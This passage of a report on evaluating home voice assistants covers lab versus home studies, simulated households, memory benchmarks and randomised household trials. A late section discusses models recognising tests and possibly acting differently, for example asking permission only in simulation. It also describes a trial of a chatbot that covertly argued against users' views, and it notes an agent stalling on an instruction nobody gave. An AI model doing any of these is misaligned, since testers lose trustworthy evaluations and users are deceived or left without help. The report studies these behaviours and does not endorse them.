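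The method significantly affected five of the six questionnaire scores. Laboratory and home ratings differed on all four scales of AttrakDiff, a questionnaire about how practical and appealing a product is. Scores on the System Usability Scale did not differ significantly between methods, which Voit and colleagues take as a sign that it is more robust. The questionnaire may also have been too imprecise to detect a difference. Among the people tested at home, answers to its ten items had a consistency of only 0.51, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want.

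The ratings in virtual reality were similar to the home ratings even though the virtual room was a copy of the laboratory, and Voit and colleagues could not explain why. The home ratings were therefore not necessarily the correct ones. With only 12 people per method, differences between the groups may also have affected the ratings.

The home test was a single guided visit, and the researchers simulated the passage of time. The plant pot's light changed from green to red while the participant watched, and the participant then watered the plant. In daily life this change could take days, and someone who had owned the pot for months might no longer notice the light. HomeLLaMA's evaluation lasted 25 days, but people used the assistant repeatedly on a laboratory PC rather than at home.

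In *Revisited*, Weiß, Angerbauer and colleagues compared the same five methods in a study of another 60 people, but tested visual guides for assembling a chair, drilling, sawing and driving screws. This time, the method had no significant effect on any of the six scores. A Bayesian analysis found the data 3.9 to 11.2 times as likely if the method had no effect as if it had one.

Perhaps a guide for sawing works the same way in any room, while a light on a plant pot has to suit the room it is in. This is speculation, and one of the two results could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to use a fixed correction to convert laboratory ratings into home ratings, because the difference may depend on the product.

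### How many requests it takes to find a rare failure

A rare failure does not necessarily take months to find. If an assistant fails at random once in 2,000 requests, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

Thirty people who each do 20 tasks in a laboratory make 600 requests, which gives a 26% chance of seeing the failure. If they don't see it, the testers still can't be confident that it is rare, because a failure that occurs in 1 of every 200 requests would also go unseen about 5% of the time.

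Suppose instead that 1,000 homes use the assistant for 12 weeks and make 37 requests a week, the average that Garg and Sengupta found for weeks in which families used their speakers. The expected number of failures is

1,000 × 37 × 12 / 2,000 = 222

With 27 requests a week, which allows for weeks without use, the expected number is 162.

Detecting these failures requires many requests, but not 12 weeks. The same 1,000 homes would produce 18 or 19 failures on average in their first week. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 6,000 requests, which could come from 300 people in a laboratory, 14 homes over 12 weeks, or a computer playing recordings overnight.

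All this assumes that every request is equally likely to fail, but in real homes failures cluster. In Mahmood and colleagues' study, two of the 15 homes produced almost half the errors. Suppose the rare failure occurs only in homes with a particular brand of microwave, found in one home in 100, and affects one in 20 requests in those homes. The overall rate is still 1 in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05), and 1,000 homes should still produce 222 failures on average.

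But those failures now come from only about ten homes. A different sample of 1,000 homes might easily include four affected homes or 17, which would produce about 90 or 380 failures. If failures were independent, the total would usually be between 190 and 250. The 444,000 requests therefore give a much less precise estimate of the failure rate than 444,000 independent requests would.

Clustering is an even bigger problem for the study with 14 homes. It has only a 13% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁴) of including at least one affected home, however many weeks it lasts. Researchers would need about 300 homes for a 95% chance. A laboratory with a different brand of microwave would never find the fault, no matter how many requests it tested.

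However, people in an affected home would notice the fault quickly, since it would happen almost twice a week. If failures were spread evenly, each home would have one only about once a year. So for clustered faults, briefly asking many households what keeps going wrong may work better than recording a few in detail.

### The limits of home studies

Detailed home studies rarely include enough households to find faults that are concentrated in a few homes. If a problem affects 5% of homes, a study of 15 homes has a 46% chance of including no affected homes (0.95¹⁵). Studying the same homes for longer would not help unless the problem takes time to develop.

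Those homes also belong to volunteers, often from similar backgrounds. When Mahmood and Huang wanted immigrants' views for their design workshops, they had to ask the research team's friends and relatives. In *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2023), Seymour, Zhan and colleagues found that 80 of 85 studies with human participants drew all or most of them from North America and Europe, while the other five were from India, Brazil and South Korea. The review covers surveys and other methods as well as home studies, but the same imbalance probably limits what home studies can show about households where, for example, three generations share a room or switch between languages.

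Most home studies also have no control group. Hu and colleagues gave a speaker to all nine of their participants with brain injuries and interviewed them every week. If a participant had felt less lonely after a month, the interviews could have helped as much as the speaker. Researchers could separate the two effects by interviewing everyone from the start but giving half the participants their speakers a month later. Brandon and colleagues' thermostat experiments show that control groups are possible in homes.

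People may behave differently when they know researchers are observing them. Hu and colleagues let participants delete recordings before sharing them, which respects their privacy but may remove the most awkward failures from the data. Still, a participant in Mahmood and Huang's study called Alexa "a circular idiot", so observation doesn't make everyone polite.

Researchers may influence participants more by helping them than by observing them. One woman told Mahmood and Huang that she discovered what Alexa could do because "you kept feeding me things". Participants who had owned Echo speakers before the study did not know many of the speakers' functions and were less inclined to try new ones. Some participants kept asking the researcher for technical help after the study ended. Ordinary owners have no researcher to call, so they may explore less and give up sooner than people in home studies.

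Finally, products can change before researchers publish their results. One command that parents used in Garg and Sengupta's 2020 paper disappeared at the end of 2018. Error rates therefore become outdated quickly, whereas families could argue over who chooses the music whichever assistant they use. Exact replication is also difficult. Kjeldskov and Skov cite Brown and colleagues, who argue that social settings vary too much for researchers to reproduce a field trial easily.

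### What would hide each problem from a laboratory test

The table groups problems that people have had with home assistants and thermostats by the condition that a typical laboratory test lacks. "Observed" means that researchers saw the problem where this condition was present, although other conditions may have contributed. "Measured" means that an experiment more directly supports the link between the problem and the condition. "Inference" means that the link is plausible but untested.

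| Problem | Missing condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A family stops using its speaker for months, then returns to it | Duration | Observed |
| Owners stop checking a learning thermostat and miss its mistakes | Duration | Observed |
| Households restrict who can use devices, then drop the restrictions | Duration | Observed |
| Follow-up questions fail once a user is confident enough to ask them | Duration | Inference |
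| The assistant can't recall whether someone took an earlier pill | Duration | Inference |
| An update breaks a command that used to work | Duration and the home | Inference |
| Relatives reword a request or replace it with their own | The home | Observed |
| A smart thermostat doesn't save the predicted amount of gas | The home | Measured |
| A lodger can't operate what the installer set up | The right people | Inference |
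| Young children treat the speaker as a friend | The right people | Inference |
| Most households never open a new skill | Stakes | Inference |
| Someone trusts wrong opening hours and makes a wasted journey | Stakes | Inference |
| Television dialogue activates the speaker | Trials | Measured |
| Alexa gets stuck repeating one syllable | Trials | Inference |
| A polite reply doesn't silence a reminder | None of the five | Inference |

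Dubois and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for any of these classifications, since they measured accidental activations using recorded television, without a household. The polite reply would be even easier to test. A tester could set a reminder, let it ring and ask participants to respond as they would at home. An ordinary laboratory test would miss the problem only if its script ended once the reminder was set.

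Six of the 15 problems involve the passage of time, but testers can find some of them without waiting for months. They can use an invented history to test questions about an earlier pill. To test follow-up questions, they could invite people who have used a different assistant for a year, although this would leave out anyone who had stopped using theirs.

The neglected thermostat is harder to test before release. Yang and colleagues needed only one return visit to find wrong settings that owners had missed, but those owners had already lived with the device for at least a year. Researchers can learn how attention generally fades from people who have owned a similar thermostat, but not which mistakes a new model will make after a year of learning from a household that has stopped checking it.

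## Simulated users and simulated households

A company about to release an assistant can't wait a year to find out what its customers will stop checking, but a simulation can cover months of use in hours. Simulated users, which are programs and usually language models, play the people in the household. Unlike a replay of old requests, they can answer questions the assistant has never asked before.

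### How a simulated test runs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant remembers that Ana likes a dim light for reading in bed. A typical test has six steps:

1. The tester writes a profile of Ana, with her goals, habits and past requests, and sets up a virtual home, which is a list of rooms, devices and their current settings.
2. A language model reads the profile and writes Ana's first request.
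3. The assistant replies or sends a command to a virtual device. The simulator rejects impossible commands and carries out the rest.
4. The model playing Ana reads the reply and either continues or ends the session.
5. The simulator moves the clock forward, perhaps by a week, and a new session begins. The assistant keeps only what it stored.
6. A program compares the state of the home with Ana's goal, and a second language model grades anything that needs judgement, such as whether a question to Ana was reasonable.

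The scoring program's conditions can be simple. An example in *HomeFlow* (2026) requires a certain lamp to be on with its brightness above 60. For judgements, *SMH-Bench* uses GPT-5, which agreed with human experts on 98% of 200 sampled cases.

Simulated rooms also need to behave plausibly. In *SimuHome* (2025), an air conditioner cools a room gradually, and researchers can move the clock forward to check whether a scheduled command worked. But a simulated lamp loses its Wi-Fi connection only if someone programs it to, and Xu and colleagues point out that a simulated command is a different kind of evidence from a confirmed change in a real service.

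With several residents, the simulator must also track what each one knows. If Ben turns the heating down while Ana is out, the simulator should not tell the model playing Ana until she feels cold or checks. *E2SIM* (2026), a system for simulating everyday life, updates a character's knowledge only when an event becomes visible to that character.

### Tests of smart-home control

HomeBench, from 2025, contains about 170,000 written instructions, some of which ask for things the home can't do. It tests whether a model turns each instruction into the right command, but it doesn't simulate how the home changes in response. SimuHome added that simulation, with 600 test cases, and SMH-Bench added follow-up requests, stored preferences and larger homes.

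When given a summary of the whole home, the best model on *SMH-Bench*, Gemini-3.1-Pro, had a success rate of 95.3% in the simplest homes and 83.8% in the largest. Models handled vague requests better when they could inspect the home before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of these requests from a summary and 91.3% when it could look things up and ask questions.

These benchmarks use written requests. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, added the sights and sounds of a room. Their benchmark has 1,360 computer-generated scenes and 272 scenes that five people acted out in real rooms. A person might point at a lamp and say "turn that off", or ask for the air conditioning "in my room", which requires the assistant to recognise the speaker. The best of 16 models was again Gemini-3.1-Pro:

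| How the request identifies the device | Gemini-3.1-Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| By pointing | 71.5% | 89.4% |
| By its sound | 80.9% | 91.7% |
| By direction, such as "on my right" | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| By the speaker's identity | 57.3% | 80.4% |
| All requests | 73.4% | 82.3% |

The model almost matched people on requests that named a device, the only kind that most earlier benchmarks include. It did worst on requests that depended on who was speaking, which matters most in a shared home. Jung and colleagues analysed the mistakes of four other models and found that a typical mistake on such requests was to choose a device, or decide that none existed, without looking up any information about the household's members.

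The overall human score doesn't quite seem to match the five human scores, which average about 85% when weighted by the number of scenes. The model may therefore trail humans by closer to 12 points than 9. Each scene is a single request, so the benchmark can't measure whether a family would give up pointing after a week of failures.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a small set of tests for breakdowns in the home itself, including cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings and updates that have to be reversed. These cases are closer to the upkeep that households with smart devices complain about.

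### Tests of memory across sessions

LongMemEval, released in 2024, has 500 questions about chat histories. The histories run from 48 to 475 sessions, according to *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the benchmark's successor for agents that work on websites. Long histories don't necessarily make questions hard. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues found in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) that 85% of LongMemEval's questions required evidence from no more than two earlier sessions.

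The Memora benchmark simulates ten people over periods of a week, a month and three months. A program first decides what information each person will give the assistant, change or withdraw, and language models then write the conversations. Three other models check that each conversation contains the intended change and no additional facts.

Memora also penalises outdated memories. For each question, testers list the valid facts an answer should include and the outdated ones it should leave out. The score is

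score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

where P is the share of valid facts included, F is the share of outdated facts left out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts on both lists. Suppose an assistant should name three current heating preferences and leave out one that has changed. If it names all four, it scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. If it leaves out the old one but also forgets a current one, it scores 0.67.

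Repeating the outdated preference is the smaller mistake by this formula, but in a home it could be the larger one, for example if the assistant heats a bedroom every night for a lodger who has moved out. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes MERIT, a benchmark that avoids this problem by scoring what the assistant does. Its harder tasks check whether the assistant acts on the latest value.

Uddin and colleagues tested four language models and six memory systems and found that they frequently reused outdated information. *DyadMem* (2026), which has 50,961 sessions, helps locate such failures. The 20 models it tested did consistently well when they were given the right memories, but much worse when they had to store, update and retrieve memories on their own. A test that supplies the right history is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant will manage its own memory.

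Assistants also need to remember whether anyone agreed to an arrangement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests this with pairs of cases in which an assistant proposes the same arrangement but the user accepts it in only one. If an assistant once offered to lower the heating on Sundays and nobody replied, it should ask again before lowering it.

People also tend to say less as they get used to an assistant. In *PEC-Home* (2026), home commands grow shorter over four levels, as if "set the bedroom lamp to 30%" became "the usual". When users' preferences changed, the accuracy of a small Llama model that could look up past records fell from 58% at the second level to 24% at the fourth. A benchmark made up only of complete sentences would miss this problem. The tests left out slower reasoning models, and the best assistants of late 2026 would probably do better.

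### Simulated people over weeks

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user has a sequence of tasks, such as ordering food or booking a trip. Between tasks, preferences appear, disappear or change, and the assistant receives new conversations and records of the user's searches and purchases, some of them irrelevant. With the whole history available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 45.6% of tasks on average over four attempts, but only 26.7% of tasks on all four. A household that asks for the same thing every week would notice this inconsistency.

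In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants follow through on problems. They wrote eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems, such as an insurer that lists a paid premium as unpaid. The assistant has to discover each problem from daily events and records, get any permission it needs and act before a deadline.

Success ranged from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for OpenAI's Astra. Astra ran in a different software setup from the other five systems, which could explain part of its lead. In 49.5% of the 2,096 failures, the assistant had obtained all the main facts in time. One assistant recorded a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another document, though nobody had told it to wait for one, and it was still waiting days later. A one-day test might have counted the waiting as sensible caution.

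These long simulations are much better evidence about changes in the assistant than about changes in the household. Sixty simulated days can show how an assistant's own notes go wrong, but the designers decided in advance what the simulated users would need, and none of those users gets bored with the assistant, unplugs it or stops checking its work.

Simulated use can also be unrealistically heavy. Memora's three-month version averages 1,991 sessions per person, about 22 a day, with around 16 turns each. Garg and Sengupta's families averaged 37 commands in a week of use. Histories as dense as Memora's are useful for testing memory, but they give an assistant far more information about a person than most households would provide in three months.

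### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) shows how much the person using an assistant can affect the result. Language models given written medical scenarios identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants who could consult the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual sources. When language models played the participants, they succeeded in about 60% of cases. Simulated users therefore revealed some of the drop, but testing with them alone would have made the success rate look almost twice as high as it was with real people.

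In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar difference with 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than a small Llama model. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people first tried the question themselves. People left out parts of the question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but they also caught some errors, which improved the results with Llama.

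Neither study took place in a home, and the researchers chose the tasks in both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people and simulators most directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, though they did not study homes either. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

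The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and accept the assistant's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. On a scale of overall resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93.

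Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not solve this. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave one model instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They also found that the scoring program often disagreed with participants about which conversations had succeeded, a problem that a more lifelike simulator wouldn't fix. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, participants judged 71% successful. They judged a third of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes.

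Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only that model moved an assistant's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks from 67% to 76%. The researchers also chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five simulated runs, so the assistant's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%.

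That apparently small error conceals larger ones in both directions. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that simulated users had always failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that simulated users had completed in three of five runs. Chance explains part of the first difference. Simulated users with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so they would probably have completed some of the "impossible" tasks in further runs. This selection effect is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though that comparison includes only three tasks.

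Seshadri and colleagues found that the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results also differed more from the real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The conversations were typed, so accents played no part. The difference could well be greater with spoken requests in a family that mixes dialects or languages.

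### Testing the simulator

A simulated user can sound natural and still be useless for finding an assistant's faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as approving broken work, favouring one assistant, ignoring its own requirements and stopping too early. They then checked whether four earlier methods for judging simulators gave each faulty version a lower score. Two methods caught six of the ten faults, one caught five and one caught none. None detected the favouritism, although it changed which assistants ranked highest.

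Their own method caught all ten faults. It compares simulated users with 351 real sessions in three ways: whether they rank assistants correctly, whether the group behaves like real users overall, and whether each simulated person keeps the goals and character of the one they represent. Because the same team designed both the faults and the method, the perfect result probably overstates how well the method works. None of the six simulators they tested was best on all three measures. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a comparison of simulated and real users in tutoring and document writing, was the best at ranking assistants but not at behaving like the people it replaced. A company could reasonably prefer it for choosing between two assistants, but not for studying why families give up on them.

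### A simulated household based on home studies

A simulation built around the problems seen in homes would need people whose behavior changes over time. Suppose Ana and Ben still disagree about the heating, and the test covers six months. At first they ask mostly for timers and music. A television is on every evening. In week six a friend stays for the weekend and mentions that she doesn't eat meat. Ana starts asking follow-up questions, then tries to hand over a weekly shopping order to the assistant. The couple stop using the assistant for five weeks, and the manufacturer updates it in month four.

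The published record can supply some of the settings:

| Feature | What published records provide | What the designer would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | 37 commands per family in active weeks (Garg and Sengupta) | How Ana's use affects Ben's |
| Reaction to failure | No second attempt after 108 of 346 problems (Mahmood and colleagues) | When someone gives up on a task for good |
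| Conflicting wishes | 1.7 thermostat overrides a day per home (Brandon and colleagues) | Who gives way, and whether they mind |
| Visitor | Individual episodes from interviews | How often visitors speak, and to whom |
| Television | Up to 0.95 accidental activations per hour in 2020 (Dubois and colleagues) | How the couple react |
| Growing ambition | One user's progress to follow-up questions, without monthly counts | How fast requests get harder |
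| Pause | An average of 15 weeks without use per family (Garg and Sengupta) | What brings people back |
| Update | The old and new software, if the manufacturer provides both | Whether people retry what once failed |

To simulate the television, the tester can play real programmes to the assistant's own wake-word detector instead of setting a rate. The other figures need more caution because they come from different households, countries and assistants, and a simulated family that combines all the averages may not resemble any real one. The records don't show, for instance, whether people who argue over heating also take longer breaks.

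The test would check the home's temperature and whether the assistant asked whose preference to follow, attributed the visitor's diet to Ana, or ordered shopping during the pause. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) includes a simpler version of the heating conflict. It gives 50 simulated Californians four variants each. The variants prioritize either comfort or shorter air-conditioning use, and either volunteer information or wait to be asked. An assistant could satisfy the wish for comfort but fail to keep running times short. The variants are for comparison, not for estimating how many Californians have each priority.

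A tester can make four copies of a simulated household and give one the pause, another the update, a third both and the last neither. If shopping orders go wrong only in the copies with the update, the tester can separate the effect of the update from that of the pause. This would be very hard to do with one real family.

Copies also let the tester check whether a result depends on a guess. If no record shows how quickly requests become harder, the tester can run one version where they get harder slowly and another where they get harder quickly. If one assistant does better than its rival in both, its lead is more dependable. If the order reverses, the result depends on the guess, and only observations from real homes can settle it.

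### Predicting the sixth month

A simulator of long-term use should be able to predict how real households will use an assistant months later. To test this, researchers could record, say, 200 homes for six months and use 150 of them to adjust the simulator. They would then give it only the first month of data from the other 50, the held-out homes, and have it predict the sixth month: how many homes are still active, what people ask for, how often they retry and who in the household does the asking.

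The prediction should beat a simple forecast, such as that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − simulator's average error / simple forecast's average error

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the simulator is no better than the simple forecast of no change. Suppose four held-out homes each give 40 commands a week in month one, but in month six they give 0, 20, 40 and 60. The simulator predicts 30 for every home, which matches the group average. But its errors for the individual homes are 30, 10, 10 and 30, an average of 20, and it misses the home that stopped using its assistant. The forecast of no change is wrong by 40, 20, 0 and 20, also an average of 20, so the simulator's skill is 0.

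Chang and colleagues ran a much easier version of this test, since they predicted results for new questions in the same kind of session rather than for the same home five months later. They trained a simulator on some of their real conversations and used it to predict how accurately people would answer other questions with an assistant's help. Training raised the correlation with the real results by 22 to 26 points.

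The home studies published so far are too small or too short for the full test, and some, like Garg and Sengupta's, include only families that had kept their speakers. Manufacturers already hold longer records and could try the test with consenting customers, though they couldn't tell from logs why someone stopped using a speaker. The data from the held-out homes should also be unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on smart-speaker studies that describe fading novelty, and could reproduce that decline in use without predicting anything about a particular family.

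Even a simulator that passed would have been shown to work only with the assistant those homes were using. A stricter test would be to tune the simulator on homes with the original Alexa and then use it to predict what happens in homes that switched to Alexa+. This is closer to what a manufacturer needs, because manufacturers want to test assistants before anyone has lived with them.

### Assistants that recognise a test

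An assistant may also behave differently when it concludes that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues (2025), found that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though less reliably than people could. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to change its behaviour, but doesn't prove that it will. For example, an assistant might ask permission for every purchase in a simulated home but not in a real one.

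Simulated households contain many clues that they are simulated, such as unfailingly polite residents, tidy device names and 22 conversations a day. More realistic simulations would remove some of these. Testers can also check whether the assistant behaves differently in simulation by comparing how often it asks for confirmation there and in ordinary use, for the same kinds of request. A large difference could mean that the assistant recognised the test, or only that real people phrase their requests differently. To tell these apart, testers could put consenting users' real requests, word for word, into the simulated home and see whether the assistant still asks for confirmation more often than in ordinary use.

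## Trials with real households before general release

A company can use simulation to cheaply reject a version that forgets preferences or buys the wrong things, but to find out whether people will keep using a new version, it has to try that version in some homes first. A randomised trial, in which researchers assign versions to households at random, would also show how much of any change is due to the version. Researchers have already run such trials of chatbots for one or two months.

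### A staged trial, step by step

The first step is to recruit a standing panel of households that agree to test successive versions over several years. Returning participants can be very useful because they know what an assistant can already do. In a design workshop that Mahmood and Huang ran, a newcomer asked whether a health assistant could warn people about high pollen levels. Two participants who had lived with Alexa in the earlier four-week study replied that it could already report the pollen count, so it could monitor the count and suggest allergy medication when needed. But this experience makes panel members less like ordinary customers. Replacing a quarter of the households each year would keep some newcomers in the panel and let researchers compare them with long-standing members.

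The new version then goes to about 30 homes for four weeks. If a fault affects one home in ten, the chance that at least one of the 30 has it is 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). The company can fix such faults before they reach many people.

In the main stage, a computer randomly assigns half the remaining households to the new version, and the other half keep the current one. Assignment is by household because relatives share a speaker. Both groups go through the same holidays and winter, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. Residents know they may get a changed version, but the people who score their interviews don't know which version a home has.

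Logs would not show a wife rewording her husband's answer until the assistant accepts it, so researchers also need samples of the conversation around the device. A week of audio in the first, third and sixth months would provide these samples without recording a family for half a year. Every adult should be able to refuse in private, since it may be hard to say no in front of a partner who wants to take part. Children should be able to refuse too, even if their parents agree. Residents can switch the recorder off when guests come and delete clips before researchers hear them.

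If one resident refuses the audio, the household should stay in the trial and the others can keep written diaries. Excluding such households would remove many of the homes most worried about privacy.

Researchers decide before the trial what would stop it. A single event might be enough, such as an assistant unlocking the front door for a stranger or silently dropping a medicine reminder. Other rules compare the two groups, and need a stricter threshold than the usual 5% because the groups are checked repeatedly. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, there is about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference between two identical versions. A common solution is to stop early only if the difference is so large that chance alone would produce it in fewer than one in 1,000 trials.

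Finally, researchers keep contacting people who stop using the assistant. Suppose each group has 300 homes and 90 in each abandon the assistant, so the true rate is 30% in both. In the group with the new version, 45 of those 90 homes also stop answering the researchers. If the researchers leave these homes out, they will find 45 abandonments among 255 homes, or 18%, and wrongly report that the new version greatly reduced abandonment.

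To make this less likely, the trial should pay people for answering questions, at the same rate whether or not they still use the speaker.

### Matching measures to problems

Each measure should be able to detect a problem that researchers have already seen in homes:

| Measure | When | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone used the assistant in the past eight weeks | Months 2 to 6, then month 12 | A family stops for half a year and then returns |
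| Requests that people have given up on but still want | Months 1 and 6 | The success rate rises because people stop trying |
| Expected success at each task, compared with checked results | Months 1, 3 and 6 | People trust wrong answers out of habit |
| Settings and running tasks, compared with what residents believe | Months 3 and 6 | A thermostat cools an empty house for months |
| Separate interviews with everyone in the home | Months 1 and 6 | The installer is happy but the lodger can't turn on a light |
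| Audio or diary samples | One week in months 1, 3 and 6 | A relative repairs requests that the log counts as successes |
| Time spent on repairs, and who does them | Every month | Updates and outages leave someone reconnecting devices |

The check in month 12 is there to catch households that return after a long pause, as the New York family did.

Some of these measures can change what they are meant to record. If researchers show a man in month three that his thermostat is wrong, he will probably correct it and may check it more often. They could avoid this by checking half the homes in month three and the other half in month six, unless they find something dangerous.

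Ratings from the first few days may also be unreliable. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) asked 12 people to use a language-model writing tool in ten sessions over three weeks. The tool helped scientists write the opening post of a thread explaining their subject. Participants took an average of 4.3 sessions to become familiar with it, and then rated it 12.1% more useful than before. Most of the increase came from one feature, which let them edit the model's instructions.

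Early ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high. However, the participants had agreed to complete ten sessions, so anyone who was losing interest had a reason to continue. They also used the tool for only one kind of writing task, and a family might need much longer to get used to an assistant that does dozens of things.

### How many households a trial needs

Suppose 30% of households abandon the current version within six months, and the company hopes that the new one will reduce this to 20%. The number of households needed in each group is approximately

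n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two abandonment rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the improvement is real, four out of five such trials will detect it. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The trial needs about 580 households across the two groups. No voice-assistant study described so far enrolled that many, even counting one-off surveys. But the Californian thermostat experiments included more than twice as many, so a trial of this size is possible.

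The result would still be fairly imprecise. If the trial found exactly 30% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. Researchers who expect to lose contact with 15% of households need to enrol about 340 per group to finish with 290. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 30% to 25%, takes about 1,250 households per group.

Interviewing more people in each home adds less information than it seems to, because relatives share the same speaker and influence each other's opinions. If each home has *m* residents whose answers have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent people is

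number of people / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If a trial has three residents in each of 290 homes, and the correlation in satisfaction between residents of the same home is 0.5, the 870 people provide about as much information about average satisfaction as 435 unrelated people. Researchers should still interview all of them, because more than the average matters.

A trial of this size also can't prove that a version is safe. If none of the 290 homes with the new version has a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one home in 100 (3/290).

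### Two long trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and every week they answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

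For the same amount of daily use, participants who used either voice became slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. This advantage shrank with heavier use. A short test of each voice would probably have missed this, because dependence takes time to develop. People who spent more time with the chatbot also ended up lonelier, but the researchers had not assigned them to longer use, so some may have talked to it more because they were becoming lonely for other reasons.

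Several features of this trial would cause problems in a study of abandonment. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed it. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which is reasonable when studying the effects of regular use, but in a home trial this rule would remove the people who were giving up the assistant. Participants received $100 for completing the study and averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, with little change over the four weeks. Their steady use doesn't show that they would have kept using the chatbot without the payment.

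The trial by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but they point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused this. A home trial that compared only an old and a new version would have the same limitation. To learn whether an assistant is better than no assistant, researchers would need a third group that receives its speakers six months later.

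The second trial gives reason not to assume that longer exposure always has a larger effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

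Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Part of the difference may be that people had more time to forget the arguments during the eight weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of persuasive conversations remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left, still far more than 1.

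The two treatments differed in more than length. The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when its subject came up, so some people may have met few of them in eight weeks. The trial therefore can't rule out that repeated arguments do harm. It does show that a test can exaggerate a product's effect by making people have conversations they would rarely choose to have. Velez and colleagues draw this conclusion about survey experiments, which supply most of the evidence on AI persuasion.

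Home trials should record how often people encounter whatever the researchers are testing. If an assistant's shopping advice seems to have no effect after six months, the advice may have been ineffective, or nobody may have asked for it.

### What NIST and companies do now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) that includes field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, then with people who tried to make them break their rules, and finally with field testers who used them for ordinary purposes.

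Field testers first chatted about a topic of their choice. They then asked for spoiler-free information about a television series, planned a meal or planned a trip, and filled in a questionnaire after each task. One question was how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* describes the setting as "simulated real-world conditions". This is a laboratory test by the definitions used for home assistants, because the sessions are short and NIST sets most of the tasks.

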